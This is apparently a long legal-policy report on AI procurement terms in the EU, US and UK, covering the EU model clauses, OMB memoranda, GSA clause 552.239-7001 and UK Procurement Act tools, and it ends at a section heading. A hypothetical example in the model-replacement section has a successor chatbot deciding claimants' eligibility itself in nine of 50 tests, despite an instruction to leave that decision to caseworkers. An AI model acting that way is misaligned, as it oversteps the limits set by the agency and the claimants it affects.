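*Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, matches the clauses' system requirements and main vendor duties to two sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk AI. That chapter has no equivalent to the clauses' rights to audit the vendor and obtain its datasets. The Act gives inspection powers to public authorities, and a customer gets them only by contract.

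| Articles in the high-risk version | Relation to the AI Act | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8: requirements for the system | Largely repeat it | Keeps them |
| 10–11: quality management, conformity assessment | Largely repeat it | Drops both |
| 12: help with the buyer's fundamental rights assessment (optional) | Supports a duty of the buyer | Makes it compulsory |
| 13: corrective action | Largely repeats it | Keeps it |
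| 14: explanation (optional) | Supports a duty of the buyer; source code goes further | Makes it compulsory, except for source code |
| 15–18: data rights and indemnities | Go beyond it | Keeps them |
| 19: publication in a register (optional) | Goes beyond it | Drops it |
| 20: audit | Goes beyond it | Drops the audit, but the vendor must still supply proof of compliance |
| 21: no extra fees | Goes beyond it | Drops it |

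The Commission has also translated the clauses. The Finnish light version, *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), lets a buyer demand documents but not interview the vendor's staff or visit its offices. It also does not specify who pays for the vendor's work.

Explanations are compulsory in the light version of the clauses but optional in the high-risk version, which seems the wrong way round. The Act places the duty to explain decisions on the buyer, as the organisation that uses the system, and the buyer often cannot explain an output without the vendor's help. The drafters may have made explanations optional because they thought the Act already covered high-risk systems, but a buyer of such a system has good reason to keep article 14, the optional explanation clause.

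### Filling in the accuracy annex

In Annex G, the parties set the accuracy that article 8 requires. It consists of a heading and one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

Suppose the welfare office receives 10,000 benefit claims a year, of which about 500 contain a serious error. A vendor offers a tool that is "95% accurate". A program that never flagged anyone would also be right about 9,500 claims in 10,000, so the figure says nothing about whether the tool works. The office could instead fill in Annex G like this:

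| Measure | Required level | What it allows in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims that contain a serious error | At least 50% | 300 of 600 flagged claims |
| Serious errors that the tool flags | At least 60% | 300 of 500 errors |
| Correct claims that the tool wrongly flags | At most 3.5% | 332 of 9,500 correct claims |
| Rate of wrong flags in any group the office lists | At most 1.25 times the rate for other claimants | 3.75% if the rate for others is 3% |

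The annex should also name the test data, for example last year's claims, which two caseworkers have checked and the vendor has never seen. It should set the sample size and say when to test, for example before delivery, every six months and after each update.

Several other articles then become easier to apply. Article 2 requires a test against thresholds set in advance, which the annex supplies. Article 9 keeps those thresholds in force until the contract ends, and an auditor under article 20 has figures to check.

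Suppose the vendor retrains the model in spring, and the tool then flags 900 claims a year, of which 315 contain a serious error. It catches 63% of the errors, slightly more than before, but only 35% of its flags are right, and it wrongly flags 6.2% of correct claims. The vendor has missed two of the agreed levels and must correct the tool immediately under article 13. Unless the vendor planned for the update in its conformity assessment, the update is also a substantial modification, so the vendor must repeat the assessment and the office may order another audit. If the annex were blank, the office would first have to persuade the vendor, or a court, that 35% is not "appropriate".

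A high threshold can also raise the price or drive bidders away. The office needs a trial on its own claims, or at least good records of past errors, to know what it can reasonably demand.

### What the buyer must add from elsewhere

The clauses form a schedule to a larger contract. Naves lists intellectual property, acceptance, payment, delivery times, applicable law and liability among the matters they leave out, along with duties under other laws such as the EU's data protection regulation. The welfare office would therefore have to settle at least the following:

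- **Acceptance.** Under the clauses, delivery is the moment when the vendor announces that the system is ready. The main contract has to give the office time to run the Annex G tests and a right to reject the tool.
- **Price.** The office might hold back part of the payment until the tool passes, or reduce the fee for each month in which it misses a level.
- **Liability.** The contract should state who pays if wrong flags lead to compensation claims, and up to what amount.
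- **Intellectual property.** The clauses allocate rights in datasets but not in the software or in changes that the office pays for.
- **Order of precedence.** Unlike Amsterdam's draft, the European clauses have no rule on conflicts with other terms, so the main contract has to rank them above the vendor's.
- **Flow-down.** The clauses do not require the vendor to impose them on the company that supplies the model.

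The office must also fill in the annexes correctly. The definition of "intended purpose" refers to Annex B, which covers datasets, but the space for describing the purpose is in Annex A. If a buyer signs the template unchanged, the parties could disagree about which use the vendor assessed.

### Before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, it moved the date for most standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, with duties for AI built into regulated products following in August 2028. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act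 is expected to take full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

The delay extends the period the clauses were written to cover. The commentary describes them as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable", according to the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*. A vendor that signs the high-risk version this month immediately owes the buyer risk management, logging and human oversight, a year before the law requires them. For now, only the buyer can enforce those duties, through contract remedies rather than a regulator's fines.

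The clauses contain no expiry date tied to the Act. A seven-year contract signed today would run for about one year before the 2027 deadline and six years after it. During those six years, the vendor would owe many of the same duties to both the buyer and the regulator.

The overlap is imperfect because the Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The law firm Baker McKenzie objected that the 2023 draft fits only purchases where the vendor is the provider and the buyer is the deployer, while real supply chains are often more complex. A buyer's role can also change. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer takes on provider-level obligations if it repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use. If the welfare office bought a general chatbot and then used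 it to screen claims, the office could face the provider's duties. The contract would help only if Annex A had listed screening as an intended purpose.

### Sanchez-Graells's criticism and the drafters' reasons

Sanchez-Graells, the law professor who doubts that public buyers can regulate by contract, called the 2023 draft an empty regulatory shell because the clauses leave the hard choices to the annexes. A buyer skilled enough to write good annexes has little need for a template. A buyer without technical staff will probably fill them in by citing an industry standard, negotiating with the vendor or asking bidders to propose their own levels, any of which makes the buyer a "rule-taker".

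On this view, having a light version creates further risks. A vendor that can influence whether its system counts as high-risk may also influence which clauses it has to sign, and a buyer that knows only the light version may not realise what is missing from it.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds the commentary of little practical help. The commentary suggests a structure for the whole contract but barely explains how to fit the clauses into it. Annex G was still blank, and Annex H, on robustness and security, was nearly blank. Sanchez-Graells proposes a library of worked-out options for each annex. Slaughter and May similarly conclude that the parties must still supply much of the technical detail.

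The texts that accompanied the clauses give the drafters' reasons for this design. Naves wanted buyers to decide case by case whether each section was sufficient and proportionate, and wrote the clauses so that they could be attached to contracts that already covered payment and liability. The Public Buyers Community also told buyers to customise the 2023 version, which it offered for trial use on its page *EU model contractual AI clauses pilot procurements AI*. A good argument for this approach is that no single error rate suits both a parking scanner and a benefit check.

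That argument explains why Annex G has no fixed numbers, but it doesn't justify the lack of examples. The Commission could have published sample annexes for a few common purchases without requiring anyone to use their figures. Sanchez-Graells is right about this, and the filled-in annex above shows how much work the template leaves to the buyer.

The clauses do contain some substantive constraints, despite the claim that they have none. Even if every technical annex is blank, the vendor must not reuse the buyer's data, must keep logs and must make it possible to override or stop the system. The 2025 update also changed more than Sanchez-Graells acknowledges. It made quality management and conformity assessment compulsory in the high-risk version, weakened the duty to explain decisions, and added a duty to correct breaches to the light version. It also removed the logging article's reference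 to industry standards, a reference Sanchez-Graells had criticised in 2023.

### Use in tenders and private contracts

There is little public evidence about whether anyone has used the clauses. The Commission's release page, the Slaughter and May briefing, the Oregon guide and Sanchez-Graells's commentary do not name any tender or signed contract that contains them. Buyers may have used them without announcing it, since contract schedules attract little attention outside the tender. In the Netherlands, Bergen op Zoom still based its 2025 clauses on Amsterdam's own text rather than the European version.

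Lawyers have recommended the clauses to private companies more confidently than the evidence warrants. In *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, Wall describes them as "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts. Wall also wrote the Oregon guide, which calls the clauses "battle-tested" but cites other law firms' recommendations, not contracts, as evidence of private adoption. Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* also presents them as a practical tool for private organisations. Such advice may well lead companies to borrow individual clauses, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

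Vendors have more reason to accept the high-risk version than the light one. Makers of high-risk systems will have to do most of the required work by December 2027 anyway, so signing early adds comparatively little work. Vendors who accept the light version take on duties that the Act does not impose on their systems. *Balancing risk with innovation*, an analysis by the Irish law firm RDJ, asks why a commercial vendor would agree to that voluntarily, and Baker McKenzie raised the same doubt. A large buyer can make acceptance a condition of bidding, but a small one that needs a particular product may have to drop the clauses to get it. The commentary on the clauses also acknowledges that the light version will not be proportionate for every purchase.

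## United States federal purchasing rules for AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issues memoranda on what their AI contracts must contain, so US agencies have less choice than European cities, which can decide whether to use the Amsterdam or EU clauses. The memoranda bind only agencies, and vendors have no duties under them until an agency writes those duties into a contract. Since October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) has had a standard clause for purchases of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots.

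### The first two OMB memoranda

OMB issued M-24-18, its first memorandum devoted to buying AI, in September 2024 under President Biden. Its strictest requirements concerned "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, systems whose output could affect, for example, a person's benefits, liberty or physical safety. An agency buying such a system had to obtain enough documentation from the vendor to test and monitor it. The vendor had to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or on a schedule that matched their severity, and could not train models on non-public agency data without consent.

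The memorandum applied to new solicitations, the documents that open a US tender, from 23 March 2025. OMB replaced it eleven days later, on 3 April, after the change of president.

The replacement, M-25-22, kept several of these protections. A contract must permanently bar the vendor from using non-public agency data, or the outputs the agency receives, to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. It must also include terms on moving data and models elsewhere, transferring knowledge and disclosing prices, to protect the agency from depending on one vendor. The memorandum exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, and does not cover national security systems.

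M-25-22 replaced the two Biden-era categories with "high-impact AI", whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, lists precautions for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The contract must let the agency carry these out, but neither memorandum specifies which documents the vendor must hand over, so two agencies can both comply while asking very different things of the same company.

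The rules took effect around the start of October 2025, 180 days after OMB issued them. They applied to new solicitations and to any option (the government's right to extend a contract on terms already agreed) that an agency exercised after that date. Agencies had until late December 2025 to update their purchasing procedures and until April 2026 to put the precautions for high-impact systems in place.

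### The order on ideological neutrality and M-26-04

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not bend its answers to favor ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of such a dogma.

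The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. This exception makes the principle easier to meet, because a vendor that publishes the instructions behind its model can argue that users can readily see any such judgments. The order also directed OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing those instructions, their specifications or their test results, and to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) where practicable.

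Each new LLM contract must require the vendor to comply with the principles. If the vendor breaches that requirement, fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time and loses the contract, it must pay the cost of taking the system out of service. Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable.

OMB carried out the order through M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal journal, describes what agencies had to do:

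- put terms on the Unbiased AI Principles into any solicitation or contract for an LLM;
- amend existing LLM contracts to the extent practicable, before exercising any option to extend them;
- update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

The second duty gives agencies some of the leverage they lack mid-contract, because a vendor that wants the next option year has a reason to accept an amendment it could otherwise refuse. The words "to the extent practicable" still allow an agency to extend the contract unamended if it cannot do without the product.

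M-26-04 also requires an agency to obtain minimum information from the vendor: the use policy, a model, system or data card (a document on how the developer built and tested the product), guidance for users, and a channel for their feedback. An agency that wants more can ask about hidden instructions, filters, bias tests, changes made by resellers, and training steps that affect factual accuracy. Large developers already publish much of the minimum information for their private customers, so this requirement probably changed their products very little.

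GSA met the March deadline for its own use of AI on the final day, 11 March, by signing an internal directive that aligned its rules for assessing, buying and monitoring AI with M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04 (GSA, 2026).

### How GSA adopted its clause

The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, is titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to *Inside Government Contracts*, a blog by the law firm Covington. The clause is a class deviation, an authorised departure from GSA's purchasing regulation for a class of contracts. When GSA published a draft for comment in June, it named a deviation, formal rulemaking or both as possible next steps.

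The deviation is part of a rolling memo, RGO-2026-01, through which GSA is rewriting its entire purchasing regulation. GSA says the project is meant to cut policies that have no basis in statute or executive order and are not essential to sound purchasing. But in the memo's April version, GSA (2026) also allowed new language required by an executive order or OMB memorandum, and told its purchasing staff to follow the deviation text instead of the codified regulation. A vendor that reads only the codified regulation would therefore miss the AI clause.

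The memo has no line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. In the July version, GSA (2026) encouraged readers to make one with AI tools. It also advised purchasing staff to try asking GSAi, the agency's chatbot, their questions before emailing the policy division.

Contracting officers, who can sign and change federal contracts, could use the clause before 19 October and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, published by the news site FedScoop, Will (2026) explains that the deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule. A later administration could therefore withdraw it without new legislation.

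GSA's regulation covers contracts that GSA awards, including those that other departments order from, but not contracts that the Defense Department signs itself. The Defense Department negotiates its own terms and accounts for nearly all the potential value that Denford and colleagues counted, so most federal AI spending is likely to fall outside the clause.

### Purchases and companies the clause covers

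The GSA's AI contract clause covers LLMs, chatbots, generative assistants and agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps, according to the law firm alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026). It also covers document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature. In each case, the clause applies only if government data goes into the LLM or comes out of it.

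The clause is "self-deleting", meaning that it can appear in a contract and have no effect. This happens if the vendor uses an LLM only in its internal systems, or if the government neither requires nor uses the LLM functions of what it buys and those functions process no government data. A company does not have to follow the clause just because it drafts its invoices with a chatbot, although Will notes that the contracting officer can specify otherwise.

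Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting vendor policy, terms of service or commercial agreement, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or using a website. Under the Dutch GIBIT terms, by contrast, the license terms of third-party software can prevail. The clause resolves only conflicts between documents, so if the model does not provide a service the agency is entitled to, the agency has a stronger claim against the vendor but still does not have the service.

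The vendor must flow the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data under the contract. A subcontractor is defined as a firm that supplies the vendor, or another subcontractor, in connection with the contract and that processes, transmits or handles government data.

The definition affects the small firm in Tillipman's example, whose document tool runs on Claude. If the tool sends each document to Anthropic's servers, Anthropic handles government data and the firm must pass the clause on to Anthropic. If the firm instead runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the model's developer never receives the data and seems to fall outside the definition.

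Vendors must use "best efforts" to investigate subcontractors before choosing them and to oversee them afterwards. They demonstrate compliance through flow-down terms, written attestations from subcontractors and records of their own checks. According to Will, the main vendor nevertheless remains responsible for carrying out the clause. A small firm can therefore be liable to the government if its supplier's signed attestation is wrong.

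Other provisions concern the origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control of models. GSA's March draft required American systems, while the June draft called for a documented risk assessment of some components, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The final clause distinguishes three kinds of open model for flow-down purposes.

| Term in the clause | What is public | Must the vendor pass the foreign-control terms down? |
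|---|---|---|
| Fully Open Model | The architecture, weights, code and datasets | No |
| Open-LLM Component | Source code, with a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it | No |
| Open-Weight Model | The weights, but not the training code and data | Yes |

The stricter treatment of open-weight models affects many popular downloadable models, because their developers release the weights but keep the training data private. One reason for the distinction may be that outsiders cannot inspect how such a model was made. The exceptions in the table concern only what a vendor must impose on its subcontractors. Wiley does not describe them as exemptions from the vendor's own duties on foreign control.

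### Limits on the use of government data

Holland & Knight reports that both 2026 drafts of the GSA clause gave the government full ownership of its data, including system inputs and outputs, and of custom developments made for it. The June draft kept the ban on using the data to train models for others, and expressly barred vendors from using it to inform their advertising, sales, strategy or operations. GSA revised the text again before September, so the list of prohibited uses may have changed. Separately, M-25-22 requires agencies to prohibit training on non-public data without consent.

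Records of how officials use a model were harder to classify than the documents they upload. An essay in Lawfare, published before the final version, pointed out that the drafts did not define "government usage context", a phrase that helped determine where the data protections began and what vendors could do with knowledge gained from federal use.

The final clause defines it as one or more records that exist because the government used the LLM under the contract. The records must also either show how the government works or reasonably support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

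Under the definition, the vendor has to consider records together, even if each would be harmless alone. Suppose an agency's staff start asking a chatbot about shortages of one antibiotic. One log entry with a time and an error code reveals nothing, but two thousand entries that show the topic, the office and a sudden rise in questions could reveal that the agency is preparing to buy the drug.

Vendors keep some material under the clause. According to Wiley, the definition of data outputs excludes technical information that the system generates about itself. The vendor's "background data" now includes reference materials, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that existed before the contract or that the vendor developed independently. The clause also lets companies that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance see government data, but only as far as the contract work requires.

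The June draft let vendors use logical separation, in which software keeps customers' data apart on shared equipment, instead of separate machines for the government, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. A vendor could demonstrate this separation by keeping its authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. If GSA kept that provision, many vendors can comply with the separation rule without changing their products.

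When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and custom developments unless the government directs otherwise in writing, and must document the deletion. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this extends to fine-tuned weights, caches, indexes and embeddings (numerical representations of text). Zava advises buyers to agree on the format of the deletion record before signing, because a record that lists only uploaded files could omit these other items.

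### Factual answers, tests and suspension

The clause contains little of the executive order's language on neutrality. It requires the vendor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This requirement closely follows the order's truth-seeking principle. The clause omits the drafts' ban on partisan or ideological judgments.

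A vendor that sells another company's model cannot train it, so its reasonable efforts will mostly mean choosing a suitable model and configuring it well. The same sentence adds a stricter duty, that the vendor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which the words "reasonable efforts" do not clearly qualify. Read literally, the clause places this duty on the vendor, whereas the order placed it on the model. A contracting officer would presumably read it as a requirement for the model's answers, but the parties could still dispute whether one overconfident answer is a breach.

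*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the list of Unbiased AI Principles from the clause, but the vendor must still supply documentation and testing methods related to them on request. The parties have to look up the principles in the executive order. Agencies must also still follow the order and M-26-04, so an agency may add its own neutrality terms when it orders from a GSA contract.

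The clause allows the government to run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. It does not appear to define ideological content. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. An agency could use the tests to find false statements about benefits law, or to pressure a vendor over answers officials dislike.

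According to Zava, the government can run its benchmarks on the system as the vendor deployed and configured it for government users. This right is valuable because the finished product can behave differently from the model alone. The vendor must make best efforts to provide the interfaces for these tests.

The government may also suspend use of the LLM at any time. The June draft tied suspension to performance problems, but the final version, as Will quotes it, has no such condition. Suspension is quicker than a damages claim, and the agency does not first have to prove that the vendor broke a rule. The agency does need a fallback, since staff may have come to rely on the LLM.

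The clause's explanation requirements are weaker than those in Amsterdam's terms. For agentic systems, the vendor must provide a summary of recorded steps, the models that handled each request, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers, as far as the system performs and records these functions. Zava quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the system lacks a required function when the government awards the contract, the vendor can develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an interim solution. Amsterdam requires the vendor to explain the individual result and makes this an obligation of result, so best efforts are not enough.

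GSA set firm deadlines for notices but looser standards for the model's behavior. A missed deadline is easy to prove, while an agency that complains about inaccurate answers has to show that the vendor's efforts were unreasonable. The clause is therefore more likely to change what vendors report than how their models respond, unless the agency adds measurable targets to its order.

### A vendor replaces the model behind a chatbot

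Suppose a federal benefits agency has placed an $800,000 order with a small vendor for a chatbot that answers claimants' questions. The chatbot uses a model that another company, the developer, runs on its own servers. The contract contains the GSA clause. On 1 February 2027 the developer announces that it will retire the model in 60 days and recommends a successor.

The developer controls this change, so the vendor must tell the agency within five business days of receiving the notice. The vendor must also make best efforts to give the agency access to the successor as soon as it becomes available.

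| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The developer tells the vendor that the current model will retire on 2 April | The vendor must tell the agency by Monday 8 February |
| Monday 1 March | The successor becomes available | The vendor must make best efforts to give the agency access at once |
| Wednesday 10 March | The vendor finds that the successor is less accurate and follows a safety instruction less reliably | The vendor must notify the government by Wednesday 17 March |
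| Monday 22 March | An engineer puts claimants' conversations into a training dataset, and a colleague notices at once | If this is a material violation, the vendor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours, by Thursday 25 March |
| Friday 2 April | The developer retires the old model | The agency can use the successor or suspend the chatbot |

From 1 March to 2 April, the agency can compare the two models. It asks each 400 past questions whose answers caseworkers have checked. The old model gets 372 right (93%) and the successor 348 (87%). The agency then gives each model 50 prompts that ask it to decide whether someone is eligible, a decision the chatbot must always leave to a caseworker. The old model leaves the decision to a caseworker all 50 times, and the successor does so 41 times.

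The 17 March notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and the negative effects the vendor found. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the vendor identifies a material change, so this notice may arrive after users have encountered the problem. In the example, the vendor discovers the weakness before the switch. It could argue that no change has yet occurred, but counting the seven days from the discovery would be safer.

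The agency can ask the vendor to add a filter that catches eligibility decisions, and then test the deployed chatbot again. It can also suspend the chatbot on 2 April. No account of the clause describes a right to keep the old model, and the vendor could not honor one here because the developer controls the servers.

The clause's accuracy duty sets no numerical minimum, so the fall from 93% to 87% is not automatically a breach. If the agency had written a 90% minimum into its order, the vendor would have missed it. The training incident is more serious, especially if the vendor fails to report it by 25 March.

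If the agency terminates the order for cause, the clause limits the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order, or $200,000. If removing the chatbot and transferring its records costs $260,000, the agency pays the remaining $60,000. The executive order contains no such cap. Without a termination for cause, the agency would probably pay the full cost.

The deadlines would differ if the vendor had built the model itself and chosen to replace it. The vendor would have to use reasonable efforts to let the agency use both versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. Developers choose their own version numbers, so a vendor may be able to shorten the test period by calling an update minor. PilieroMazza described these periods in the June draft and judged them far less burdensome than the earlier version.

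A recent model retirement suggests the notice windows are often feasible. Zava reports that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet would retire on 30 November, which gave them 61 days. A vendor that forwarded such a notice after five business days would leave its customer more than seven weeks. But OpenAI had scheduled its Evals tools, which customers use to test models, to shut down the same day as the Claude retirement. An agency that relies on a developer's testing tools can lose them just when it needs to compare two models, so it should keep its own questions and scoring method.

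### Schedule contracts and a government-wide rule

The clause will matter most if GSA adds it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its collection of long-term contracts that agencies across the government order from. GSA updates these contracts through mass modifications, which, as Covington explains, apply the same changes to all Schedule contract holders regardless of when they signed. One modification can reach far more vendors than a single agency could by renegotiating its own contracts.

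GSA planned to add the AI clause to its Schedule contracts through an update called Refresh 34. Wiley gave the scheduled date as 6 November 2026, and Covington reported that GSA had previewed the update on 5 October, for release in November. Neither confirms that GSA issued the update, so the clause's addition remains unconfirmed as of early December. Schedule holders also normally have to accept a refresh before it changes their contracts. Meanwhile, contracting officers can add the clause to individual contracts under the deviation.

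GSA plans to issue a formal rule, with publication in the Federal Register and another round of public comments, but it has not announced a date. That rule would amend GSA's own regulation. A government-wide rule would normally go into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the FAR Council maintains and is now rewriting.

No government-wide AI clause appears imminent. In late October, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported on calls for the council to act. It also noted that no federal purchasing rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. For now, departments that buy outside GSA must write their own contract terms to implement the OMB memoranda, and those terms may differ between departments.

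### State purchasing rules

States set their own purchasing rules, and California's are among the most developed. Its rules for generative AI, which grew out of a 2023 executive order, require bidders to disclose whether their product or service includes generative AI, even if it comes from a subcontractor. Bidders describe the AI on a standard form, the GenAI Reporting and Factsheet. The state can then reject a bid that carries too much risk or add special AI provisions to the contract, so officials can negotiate while they still have leverage. The form resembles San José's AI FactSheet and has the same weakness if nobody requires vendors to update their answers. States may find purchasing rules safer than general AI laws, because President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI regulation proposed that Congress override some state AI laws but exempted those on states' own purchasing and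 use of AI.

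## United Kingdom purchasing rules for AI

The UK government advises its departments on buying AI but does not give them a standard AI clause like Amsterdam's or the GSA's. An AI vendor's binding duties therefore come mostly from general contract terms on data, performance and publication. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has set firmer conditions for software that writes notes during medical appointments.

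### Advice to departments

The oldest text still in circulation is the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), which its Office for AI developed with the World Economic Forum. The guidelines, which bind neither departments nor vendors, advise a department to find out where a vendor's training data came from, avoid "black box" algorithms, and agree with the vendor how to monitor the model after delivery. For inspections, they advise only that buyers "can also consider the requirement for independent audits of the algorithms".

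The government has issued newer documents but has not formally replaced the guidelines, which carried no withdrawal notice in late 2025. Its AI Playbook, published in February 2025, has a chapter on buying AI and covers security, data protection and inventories of AI systems. Like the guidelines, the playbook does not bind vendors. The law firm Burges Salmon includes transparency for buyers among the contract issues it raises in *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government published*.

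The UK Government's current procurement policy note on AI, *PPN 017* (2025), came out in the same month. The government uses these notes to announce purchasing policy to departments. This one is an "information note", which does not call for any new action. It offers three sample questions for bidders. Two are about using AI to write the bid, and the third is whether "AI or machine learning technologies" are "used as part of the products/services" on offer. A vendor that answers yes to the third then describes how.

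Departments do not have to ask these questions, and they should not score the answers or otherwise consider them when assessing a bid. A vendor can therefore answer the sample question in one vague sentence without losing points. A department that wants to compare bidders' AI has to write its own questions and explain the scoring in the tender documents.

PPN 017 comes close to a contract clause in one example, in which a department buys a video-conferencing system. The vendor may be able to add automatic transcription, which would give it records of government meetings. PPN 017 advises contract terms that stop the vendor from training on this material "unless this has been specifically agreed and approved in writing", but does not supply the wording, so each department has to draft its own. The UK Government's list of *Procurement Policy Notes* had reached number 026 by late November 2026,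 with no sign that the government had withdrawn or replaced PPN 017.

The UK Government's *PPN 025* (June 2026) is firmer but has a different purpose. Under the note, departments should identify AI purchases that matter to national security and consult the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology early. The government describes this as a shift to a "more interventionist, market-shaping approach", but the note sets no terms on how a model must behave. It also encourages departments to use the national security exemption in the Procurement Act 2023 where they can justify it. The Act's publication duties generally don't apply to exempt purchases, so the public could learn less about some of the most sensitive AI contracts.

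### General contract terms that cover AI

The Cabinet Office publishes three template contracts, for large, medium and small purchases. According to its *Government Standard Contracts for Procurement*, central government bodies should start from one of these for bespoke purchases, unless a more suitable form exists. The template for large purchases, the *Model Services Contract* (2023), is for complex services worth more than £20 million.

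The Cabinet Office revised this template in February 2025 to match the Procurement Act and a series of policy notes. It added an optional schedule on carbon reduction and updated the terms on prompt payment, modern slavery and cybersecurity certificates. The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract List of Changes* (2025) has no entry for the AI note, so the revision did not turn that policy into contract wording.

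A general clause nevertheless prohibits an AI vendor from storing, copying, disclosing or using government data except to perform the contract or with the department's written authorisation. Government data includes what the department supplies, what the vendor must generate or process under the contract, and metadata about either. Training a commercial model on a department's case files would normally breach this clause, although it contains no wording about training. The 2025 revision added an exception for data the vendor has an independent right to hold, and a vendor might try to extend it to usage records.

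Departments can use the Procurement Act to measure an AI product and publish the results. Before signing a contract worth more than £5 million, a buyer must set at least three key performance indicators (KPIs), unless it considers that KPIs could not properly assess the vendor's work. The buyer must publish the KPIs and, at least once a year, assess the vendor against them and publish the results. The ratings run from "Good" to "Inadequate".

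Suppose the welfare office is a British department that pays £6 million for its fraud tool. It could use its earlier 50% target for correct flags as a KPI. If an update then lowered the figure to 35%, the office would have to publish a poor rating, which the vendor's other customers could see. But the Act does not require any KPI to concern the AI. If the office chose uptime, helpdesk response times and invoice accuracy instead, the tool would be rated "Good" for meeting them even if it wrongly accused people. The office also has to choose its KPIs early, because the Cabinet Office's revision removed the buyer's right to change them without the vendor's agreement.

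The template lets the department publish the contract where the Act permits or requires it, after removing exempt material. The vendor can list what it considers commercially sensitive, but the department decides what to withhold.

The Act also lets buyers exclude vendors from tenders on listed grounds, including a serious breach of an earlier public contract. Under the template, a department can terminate if the vendor becomes excludable after signature, and it then pays only the charges already due. The same right applies if a subcontractor becomes excludable, though the vendor gets a reasonable opportunity to replace it. None of the grounds is specific to AI, but a vendor that seriously breached an AI clause could be excluded. Exclusion threatens a vendor's sales to the whole public sector, whereas damages concern one contract.

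### Vendors' own terms in framework purchases

Departments buy much of their standard technology through frameworks, under which the government has already approved the vendors and settled the basic terms. The Government Commercial Agency, known as the Crown Commercial Service until April 2026, runs one purchasing system for AI. The AI-specific terms it advertises for this system cover intellectual property, not audits or model behavior.

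A buyer can add special terms to an order. The Department for Work and Pensions' *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2021), an order to the French company Bayes Impact through the AI purchasing system, lists special terms as "Not Applicable". This single order shows that a large department could buy through the system without adding special terms, but it does not establish general practice.

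Public bodies buy cloud services through another framework, G-Cloud. Its latest edition allows vendors' own terms, subject to rules, and places them higher in the order of precedence, according to slides from the Crown Commercial Service's *Supplier Session for GC15* (2025). One vendor's *General Supplier Terms* (2026) bring its acceptable use policy into the contract only as far as the order form refers to it. The GSA clause, by contrast, overrides such policies. G-Cloud's schedule on implementation and testing is not mandatory either, though Local Government Lawyer calls it a welcome improvement on the previous edition. The order form still ranks first, so a department that wants an AI term to prevail can put it there.

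Frameworks also lengthen the supply chain. Departments have generally bought access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind models from cloud companies that resell it, because the three developers did not sell directly through the frameworks. The department's contract is then with the reseller, which cannot retrain the model.

### How the transparency standard reaches vendors

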